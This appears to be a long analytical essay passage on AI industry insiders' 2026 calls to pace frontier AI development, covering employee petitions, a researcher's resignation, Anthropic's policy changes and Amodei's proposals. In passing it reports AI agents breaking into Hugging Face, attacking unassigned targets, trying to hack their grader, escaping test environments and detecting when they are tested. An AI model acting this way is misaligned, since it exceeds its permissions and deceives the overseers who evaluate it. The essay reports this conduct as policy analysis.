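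Zuckerberg's position is the hardest to reconcile with that of the signers. On the day they published their statement, he published an essay arguing that the safest course is to give everyone access to "personal superintelligence", so that a few companies and governments cannot control it. His own chief scientist was asking for a way to slow the same technology. A society could pace development and then distribute the results widely, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but Zuckerberg and the signers are motivated by different fears.

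### What had changed by July

Anthropic had made most of the argument nearly eight weeks earlier, in *When AI builds itself*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarises Anthropic's evidence. Besides the share of code that Claude was writing, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. It also cited measurements by METR, which evaluates AI models, of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. Their length was doubling about every four months and had grown from four minutes in March 2024 to around 12 hours.

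Anthropic argued from these trends that AI might design its own successors sooner than most institutions were ready for. Clark had put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent. A slowdown would work only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could check on one another. Anthropic planned to bring together governments, scientists and competitors to work out how to arrange this, Philstar (2026) reported.

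Scientific American accurately described the paper as a call for companies to be ready to slow down. In a stronger passage, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic wrote that if an effective slowdown were possible, it "would likely be a good thing". The July signers said only that the world might need the option of slowing down.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the paper a "bait and switch", because its evidence was about faster programming under human supervision, while its warning was about AI that improves itself without people. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, argued that physical limits and the weaknesses of current models put real self-improvement much further away. Marcus is right that the evidence and the warning are about different things. A company can write code eight times as fast without doing research eight times as fast, since somebody still has to decide what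 to try and wait for the experiments. But Anthropic had itself said that AI could not yet improve itself without people, and the case for preparing early doesn't require that it already can. Others noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public three days before it released the paper, so alarming figures about its own model could also impress investors.

Altman had previously dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". But the week after the June paper, he and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. The July signers asked for tools and did not mention an organisation. Their statement was milder in that respect than what OpenAI's leaders had already published, so an OpenAI employee could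 sign it without contradicting them.

Staff of rival companies had also acted together that February, when Google and OpenAI employees signed their open letter backing the limits that Anthropic was defending against the US Department of War. According to Fudan University's account, Anthropic's refusal to drop its two restrictions led the president to order federal agencies to stop using its technology on 27 February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk the same day. Anthropic sued and said the decision would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

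The February signers were asking their employers to turn down a powerful customer, a more uncomfortable request than asking for tools the employer already wants. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, to use their AI on classified networks. The letter did not keep either company out of military work, although it had asked only for limits on that work. It did show that employees of two competitors could agree on a text quickly. It is unknown whether the letter helped the July organisers.

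On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The organisers had probably started work before then, because seven days is a short time to draft a statement, discuss the wording with OpenAI and collect more than a thousand signatures. The breach may have persuaded more people to sign. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in his comment.

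The breach also shows that a company can stop by itself for a while. Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. This doesn't refute the signers' argument about competition, because a short stop to fix a security failure harms a company much less than falling behind for good. But it means their argument applies much better to long slowdowns than to short ones.

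### The reasons they gave

Seventy signers, about 6 percent of the total, had left comments by the first evening. They wrote in a personal capacity and may be more worried than the signers who didn't comment. Their reasons fall into roughly five kinds, though many gave more than one.

**Speed** seems to be the most common reason. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote code with some help from Claude a year earlier, but now gives Claude high-level instructions and lets it run the experiments. Joseph wrote that every month models do more of the work of training their successors, and that he was not sure "if or where it tops out". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to keep up with new risks. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote elsewhere that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now "kind of" wished they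 were harder.

These comments are the most informative because outsiders can't see this work for themselves, but a company advertising its models would also want people to hear them. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, wrote on his blog that every signer he knew was sincere, and that critics might be looking for ulterior motives because the alternative was too disturbing (O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). He can vouch only for the people he knows, but it would be strange for an engineer to advertise a product by saying that it frightens him.

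**Inability to stop alone.** Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Jon Wolverton, also at Google, thought competition was making all the labs minimise their work on catastrophic risks.

The signers disagreed about which competitor is the problem. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that coordination among American labs could be straightforward, but that an arms race with China was a much larger threat. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while others advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google was more hopeful because China had said it wanted to collaborate.

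**Misuse.** Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, cited her team's tests, in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of the best models, but still worried that large numbers of mediocre agents could attack hospitals and schools around the clock. Pacing the frontier would do little about this danger, since mediocre models already exist.

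Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that elected governments should set the pace but cannot unless companies tell them much more about training and internal use. Toby Scales of Google Cloud did not want "the demands of capital markets" alone to shape the transformation. Others were more worried about what governments would do with the power. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, warned that many slowdown proposals would put AI under the control of a few people. He still signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would probably be worse.

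John Schulman said the list would create "common knowledge", a term the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had also used. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, said this could make coordination possible, because people in China, the United States and the various labs would all see that the others also want to slow down. David Clyde, who works on the early stages of training at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. He was not sure the world could arrange one in time, but he thought showing broad agreement was a useful step.

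Klingner's mechanism needs both the United States and China. The list is well suited to creating common knowledge among American companies, but it does much less to create it in China because hardly anyone from a Chinese lab is on it.

### How the companies answered

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement on the day it came out. OpenAI wrote that AI progress may at some point accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", as quoted in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI also hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the petition and referred to its own June research. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google had not replied when CNN published its report, which ABC11 carried.

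Neither endorsement included a promise to change the company's own plans. The day after the launch, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that pacing was "in everyone's interest". In his meetings with the administration that week, he mainly previewed Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model yet. This is what one would expect from a company that wants a common rule and intends to race until it gets one, but also from a company that merely likes the idea.

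OpenAI had also just signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July that defends openly released models. By early August, 235 companies had signed it. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that some of the same labs had championed openness only days before the pacing statement.

A company can consistently support both as long as open models stay well behind the frontier. Governments could then pace the few leading developers while everyone else used older models freely. But the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had just reached frontier-level performance. If open models keep up with the best closed ones, nobody can recall the most capable systems once they are released, and a slowdown that covers only closed American models would achieve little.

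The companies could have taken some steps without waiting for the US government. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on how to align and control AI that improves itself. Shavit wanted the company's leaders to move many more people onto this work, and doubted they would unless researchers pushed for it "with their voices and feet". The estimate, which appears in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, is one person's impression. If it is even roughly right, OpenAI had considerable room to act on the signers' concerns by reassigning researchers, without a treaty with China.

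### Too weak, or too vague?

Soares was glad that the statement existed but thought it fell far short of candour. He would have preferred it to say that the world may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording but defended the published version because the organisers would have lost many signatures by using the word "stop".

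The superintelligence statement partly supports him. It called for a prohibition, and only fifteen current employees of the three leading companies signed it, while more than a thousand signed the July statement on its first day. The milder wording was not the only reason for the difference, because the breach, the June papers and the companies' own support also helped.

Some signers are more worried than the statement's mild wording suggests. Drake Thomas of Anthropic gave what he called very approximate odds: roughly 40 percent for an outcome about as bad as human extinction, and another 30 percent for a future that wastes nearly all of its potential. He still endorsed the text as written and thought it was close to the best one that so many people could have signed.

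The complaint about vagueness is more serious than the one about weakness. Nolan found the language careful and "slightly vague", and Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta who signed, said that people needed much more clarity about what pacing means. Signers certainly mean different things by it:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.
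- Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".
- Grace Atwood of Anthropic did not want research to go any slower. She wanted the industry to move more of its effort into safety.

Ball wants a slowdown that would still leave AI improving faster than it does now. He and others expect automated research to speed up progress enormously, and a limit could prevent most of that acceleration. This can sound odd to people who do not expect the acceleration, because they take "slow down" to mean losing something they already have.

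People who defend the vagueness usually say that everyone can agree to build the tools now and argue about their use later. Song made this case in her comment, writing that pacing might do more harm than good if governments design it badly, and that they cannot design it well in the middle of a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google signed for a similar reason, although he thinks any attempt at pacing will be extremely difficult.

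This defence is only partly right, because different kinds of pacing need different tools. To enforce Carroll's ban, inspectors would have to detect any large training run. Ball's speed limit requires an agreed measure of how fast AI is improving, and none exists. For Atwood's version, an auditor would need to know how each company divides its researchers and computing power between safety and everything else. A government that tried to build "the tools" would soon have to choose which ones to build.

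Some possible tools are already fairly concrete. Soares's institute has studied how to verify what AI chips have been doing. If a company reports a computation in enough detail, an inspector can repeat it and reproduce the result bit for bit. Inspectors could therefore rerun a small random sample of the reported work to catch a company that was secretly doing something else. They would need another way to find chips that the company had not declared.

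Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, suggested starting with American companies. They would form a consortium with a narrow exemption from competition law, allowing them to share safety practices, pay for independent testing and coordinate delays. Chan and Penington had both mentioned competition law as an obstacle. Hammond admitted his plan leaves China for later. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

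O'Callahan offered a reason to be less pessimistic about checking on China. Its leading companies currently publish their models, so everyone would notice if they stopped. This helps somewhat, but a Chinese lab could keep publishing ordinary models while secretly training a much better one. So could an American lab, and American labs publish less to begin with.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objected to the premise that companies need any of this before they can stop. He did not think it rational for anyone at a frontier lab to work on capabilities. In his view the companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger was already high enough to make stopping worthwhile, and each person or lab that stopped would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but said he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier. Irving's argument depends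 on how dangerous the next few models are, and the signers were divided on that.

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that the top scientists at their companies had called for "a pause button", and told the three men to pause AI development immediately. His description was a reasonable simplification of the request, but the signers had not asked anyone to start a pause. The White House responded in September with a much softer measure, a voluntary accord.

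## Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026: can one warn and keep building?

Jacob Coxon was one of more than five hundred Anthropic employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned and announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger but stayed in his job.

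### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon, then 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered the more cautious of the two, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Pretraining strongly affects how capable a model becomes, so Coxon's job, unlike Hubinger's safety work, was to build the technology he was worried about.

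Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

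Coxon's accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that he did not call either company's safety work fake. He thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. The word "whistleblower" in Mills's headline is too strong, because Coxon revealed no particular breach or incident.

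A reporter who covers AI at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". The complaint is mostly fair. Coxon urged other researchers to rethink their work and "call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), but he did not say which conditions. His most concrete claim, made in the interview with Mills, was that models now routinely detect when somebody is testing them. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

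Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, where staff own none of their shares until they have stayed for six. His first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the company went public at a value of more than a trillion dollars. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which makes his resignation slightly weaker evidence that he was sincere. But he attacked OpenAI in the same sentence as Anthropic, and the coordinated slowdown he wanted would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI shares too.

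### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger, who had signed the Red Lines call a year earlier, wrote within a day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (getting it to do what its developers intend) and that the company was "not clearly on track". Stanciuc takes this to mean that Anthropic is not on a path to finding a plan, a slightly stronger claim than Hubinger's.

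The 10 percent figure is Hubinger's personal judgement. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 1 percent a year, roughly a million times the yearly limit that Stuart Russell wants. But Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low. He evidently expects most of the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet, which helps to explain how he can hold this view and stay in his job.

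Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Senior employees see more of the unreleased models, so their concern may be better informed. They also tend to own more shares, so a sceptic could attribute their stated concern to financial interest.

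An Anthropic spokesperson was more reassuring, saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This is compatible with Hubinger's admission, since even some of the strongest safeguards in the industry may still be too weak. Dario Amodei agreed with much of what Coxon had said and soon called for a slowdown himself. David Sacks claimed that the resignation was orchestrated.

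### Three accusations under one word

People who call AI insiders hypocrites may mean that the insiders do not believe their own warnings, that they believe them and are wrong to keep building, or that they are bringing the danger closer whatever they believe. An answer to one of these accusations does not necessarily answer the others.

Insincerity is the easiest explanation to test, and it fits this case poorly. Axios reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them. Both companies had a financial motive, since they were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Coxon left before he could profit from a higher share price, and Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its central technical problem.

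Anthropic also warned investors that its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Lawyers list almost every imaginable risk in such filings, but this one had already come true in February, when the government cut the company off for refusing to drop its limits on military use.

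Still, belief comes in degrees. Someone can sincerely say "10 percent" in conversation and then plan a career and a pension as if the risk were zero. Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, or sell tickets for it.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In his view, Anthropic's staff are publicly claiming to build what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction, and admitting that they probably can't prevent its accidental release. He adds that they "declared that they have no interest in stopping". That is unfair, because neither Hubinger nor Marks wrote that, and hundreds of their colleagues had asked for a way to slow down. But ordinary morality supports his complaint. It is usually wrong to expose other people to a serious risk of death without their consent,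 even if you sincerely hope they will benefit.

Strictly speaking, a hypocrite breaks a standard that they set for others. Someone who campaigns for higher taxes without volunteering extra money is not a hypocrite, because they want a rule that would bind them too. The July signers can make the same defense. But the campaigner harms nobody while waiting for the law to change, whereas the AI company, by its own account, might harm people. So the insiders may be doing something wrong even if they are not hypocrites.

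The accusation that they speed up the danger does not depend on their motives. Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough, and this added another company competing to build the most advanced AI. Coxon told Mills that what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helps justify pressing ahead. A reputation for caution can also attract researchers who would otherwise have avoided this work.

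### The usual defences

Coxon said the reasoning at Anthropic was that nobody else would act responsibly, so the company had to build the technology itself despite the risk. Individual employees similarly argue that if they quit, someone who cares less will take the job.

How good this argument is depends on the job. Coxon's replacement may well care less about extinction, but a pretraining researcher's worry makes little difference to the model they train. If the replacement is also slightly less skilled, the company slows down slightly, which is what a worried person should want. Hubinger has a better case for staying, provided the next person in line would do his job less well.

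Some invented numbers illustrate what the defence requires when applied to a whole company. Suppose three labs, one more careful than the others, are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful lab gets there first and 15 percent if either of the others does. The overall chance is the average of 5, 15 and 15, or about 11.7 percent. If the careful lab closes and the others carry on as before, the chance rises to 15 percent, so the careful lab's presence lowers it by about 3.3 percentage points.

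Suppose the extra competition makes all three labs hurry, adding 4 percentage points to each figure. The average of 9, 19 and 19 is about 15.7 percent, and the world would be better off without the careful lab. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the defence works only if Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals and doesn't make them hurry much, and people who work there have an obvious incentive to believe both.

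One defence specific to safety researchers is that they need access to the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this case in an older profile on cur.at. In 15 years as a theoretical physicist, he had learned that "theorists have no clue what's going on" without contact with what they study. In AI that is the model, and few places outside well-funded companies can build one. The profile's writer called this a rather self-serving conclusion for a company that needs to raise billions of dollars.

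Kaplan is right about a good deal of research, though. Studying how a model behaves when it suspects a test requires a model that suspects tests. This supports Hubinger's decision to stay, but it would not have given Coxon a reason to stay, and it doesn't give one to the people who sell Claude to businesses. It is also a better argument for studying frontier models than for training the next one. If Amodei keeps his promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, safety researchers will have less need to work at the company.

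Staff also say that warnings from inside carry more weight, and the reaction to Coxon's resignation supports this claim. Newport had heard similar warnings from former employees before, and found the replies from current employees more shocking than the resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that legislation was needed because "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. Axios said it was reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, though it called their warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

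On the other hand, Coxon got his very large audience by leaving. He can only do that once, and what he knows will soon be out of date, while Hubinger can speak again next year with fresher knowledge if he still has his job. It is less clear how much influence worried employees have over their own company, since Anthropic had plenty of them in February 2026 and still dropped its promise to pause.

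The last defence is that only a rule for everyone would help. In the two-company example, a company can sensibly ask for a penalty on racing and keep racing until the penalty arrives. Stanciuc likewise calls the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap". That describes most employees fairly well, but it is too generous to Anthropic's founders, who knew about the race and chose to enter it.

The defence also applies only to what competition forces a company to do. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August before resuming under tighter controls. The day before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily because the world was unprepared. If Pachocki was right, companies are freer to slow down than this defence implies.

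Newport thinks they could stop the riskiest work today with "essentially zero impact" on projected revenue. By the riskiest work, he means a narrow class of AI agents. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. He says the dangerous ones have hacking tools and few checks on their actions, use models without the normal guardrails, and run for days with no human watching.

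His proposal addresses the summer's break-ins, in which models escaped from test environments, better than it addresses Hubinger's fear of superintelligence. Newport does not believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own. Companies also hope to sell agents that work for days unsupervised, so abandoning that research would cost them potential revenue. But they could watch their most dangerous experiments more closely without waiting for a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after the break-ins to add monitoring. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* similarly argued that the recorded incidents justify tighter oversight but not panic.

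Anyone who justifies continuing to build AI by saying that a common rule is needed is also obliged to support one when legislators propose it. An engineer can do this by signing a petition. Outsiders can check whether a company does it by comparing its lobbying record with its warnings.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company tests its models and strengthens safeguards as the models become more capable. It included a pledge to halt development if Anthropic could not control the risks, but the company removed that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. TBPN Digest (2026) attributes the removal to competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation.

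Competition alone can't explain the change, because OpenAI and Google were already racing when Anthropic first adopted the policy in 2023. The company had probably hoped that rivals and governments would follow its example, and lost patience when they did not. Its argument also applies only to pausing alone, so a company that accepts it can still promise to pause if its main rivals do.

A promise to stop is tested only when it requires stopping. Anthropic withdrew this one while its models were rapidly becoming more capable, so outsiders never learned whether it would have kept it. When it answered Coxon in September, the company again pointed to the policy, which City AM describes as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Because Anthropic already changed the policy once under pressure, in February, it is safer to read it as a description of what the company currently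 intends.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks its policy always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms. For example, criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, and someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data.

"Veneer" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal that month to drop its two limits on military use, at a cost it later put at billions of dollars. A company that cared only about looking safe would probably have dropped them.

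But the episode also undermines Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge. Other companies were ready to supply the Department of War, and several soon agreed to. If Anthropic had followed the logic of "a less careful rival will do it anyway", it would have kept the contract and tried to be a moderating influence. Instead it refused on principle, which shows that it can accept a large loss to uphold a limit even when a competitor is ready to step in. It therefore needs another argument for why a pause is different. Its best argument is probably that refusing a contract costs money, while a long pause could end Anthropic's place at the frontier and, with it, any influence over how others build AI.

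Other companies were moving in the same direction. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually abandoned earlier bans on military applications. Axios covered the report in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's two remaining limits were once part of a much broader restriction.

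### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accused his company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". They wrote that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They concluded that it is "not a safe AI company".

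The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Nate Soares and Geoffrey Irving, who had both criticized the July statement or its premises, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and posts as "Beff Jezos". The names displayed on the site include xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin and former OpenAI researcher Gretchen Krueger, but apparently nobody who currently works at a frontier company.

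Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the people in this coalition "disagree on almost everything", which explains why the text contains no policy. Soares wants governments to halt the race and Verdon wants it to go faster, so no law could please them both, but they can still agree that Anthropic should not win.

The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), sets out the nonprofit's case in more detail, and Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) summarises it. The most damaging charge is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. It is damaging because the company's excuse for building dangerous technology is that it does so reluctantly, to keep less careful people from getting there first. Investors who buy shares because of its advantage in self-improvement will want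 Anthropic to press it. In fairness, a company selling shares has to tell investors what it is doing, and Anthropic's prospectus also warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The complaint about weakened pledges is accurate, except for the word "quietly", since Kaplan had defended the February change in the press. The complaint about lobbying is harder to judge. The signers say Anthropic lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, and the Center for AI Safety adds that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A company could do both by supporting rules that burden its rivals and resisting those that burden it. Anthropic's lukewarm position on SB 1047 was more favorable than those of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but one might expect a company that says only common rules can help to support the bill wholeheartedly.

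The signers say they singled out Anthropic because no other company in the race portrays itself as an AI safety company. This makes sense as a charge of hypocrisy, but it spares companies that never promised much. The Future of Life Institute, whose chair Max Tegmark signed the statement, gave failing grades for safety that summer to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. The grades and the statement do not conflict, because a company can be safer than those three and still not be safe. But a customer who left Anthropic for xAI because of the statement would have misunderstood the problem, since xAI received the lower grade.

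On 19 November more than a hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler cofounded Guidelight AI Standards, which had helped to organise the July statement that Amodei signed. Anyone who thinks superintelligence will probably be fatal and that Anthropic will probably build it first has to reach the same conclusion, however careful they think Anthropic is, so the remark is less of an insult than it sounds.

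An Anthropic spokesperson answered the critics in Nolan's article by saying that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety". The idea is that a company that succeeds commercially while being careful will push its competitors to be careful too. If this works, it would be a good reply to the accusation that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes its rivals hurry.

There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's policy. However, Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that large labs facing similar regulatory pressure might have developed similar frameworks anyway, and that the claim is hard to falsify. He also argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts.

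If rivals copy Anthropic when it tightens its rules, they may also copy it when it loosens them, so it can't easily take credit for their good policies and disclaim any responsibility for the bad ones. The wider retreat from safety pledges that Axios reported came less than five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's decision caused the retreat, since all the companies were under the same commercial pressure.

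## Amodei's call to slow down, autumn 2026, and the charge of regulatory capture

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He had already signed the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, but his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* included a plan, and in November he added an outline for legislation. Critics had already accused AI executives of regulatory capture in 2023, the year OpenAI proposed licences and an international inspection agency but gave few details. Amodei's proposals are specific enough to work out who would gain from them and who would lose.

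### Two reasons and three steps

Amodei gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The second is the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

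He also thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those failures. He compares studying them in those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models fail in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Taken alone, this argument could justify putting off a slowdown forever, since next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's, so it depends on his claim that the dangerous models are close.

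His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised in September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators: outside assessors with employee-like access check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models | Each frontier company, ideally because governments require it | To start now, whatever its rivals do |
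| Democratic coordination: common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law is an obstacle | Nothing on its own |
| Global coordination: agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's, as far as anyone can verify them | The United States and other democracies | Nothing on its own |

The only step that binds Anthropic is its voluntary pledge to work with embedded evaluators. The company has kept the pledge so far, and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Evaluators don't slow AI development, but they make it easier to detect a company that breaks a limit on the pace of development, which matters a great deal once a limit exists. In September, Anthropic left the limit itself to the steps that depend on others.

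### What Altman and Musk agreed to

The other chief executives replied quickly. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) recounts their replies as a later lawsuit describes them. Elon Musk shared the proposal within about an hour, writing "Dario is right." Sam Altman then wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to the industry standards body he had proposed in July.

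Musk's three-word reply did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Altman's reply was more substantial, but he made a promise about evaluators, not speed. He welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. Two days after the essay, he went a little further and said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

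Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's proposal, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train their models, so Huang had a commercial reason to object. Amodei's critics said that Amodei also had a commercial reason to make the proposal.

### The November sequel

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five principles for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them:

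1. Risk assessments. A company would assess a frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, not only at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. The government or licensed private testers could block a model's release and even its training inside the company.
3. Embedded evaluators. The law would require what Anthropic and OpenAI had promised voluntarily.
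4. A speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Pacing the frontier. Capability thresholds would stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

Amodei wants the waiting period to last 60 to 90 days. If, to take an extreme case, each model could build its successor in two weeks, there could be 26 generations in a year. With a 90-day wait, each generation would take 104 days, so there would be three or four a year. If each generation took six months, the same wait would reduce the number only from two a year to about 1.3. The rule would therefore slow development most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks it is needed. The real effect would be smaller than in these calculations, because researchers could keep using the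 previous model while they wait.

Someone would also have to decide when a model is "significantly more capable". A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them significant. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability based on perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. This would help, but it would also give companies a reason to train models that score poorly on the measure and do well at everything else.

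Anthropic also took several steps alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security teams may use it. It postponed pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred others. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, improve.

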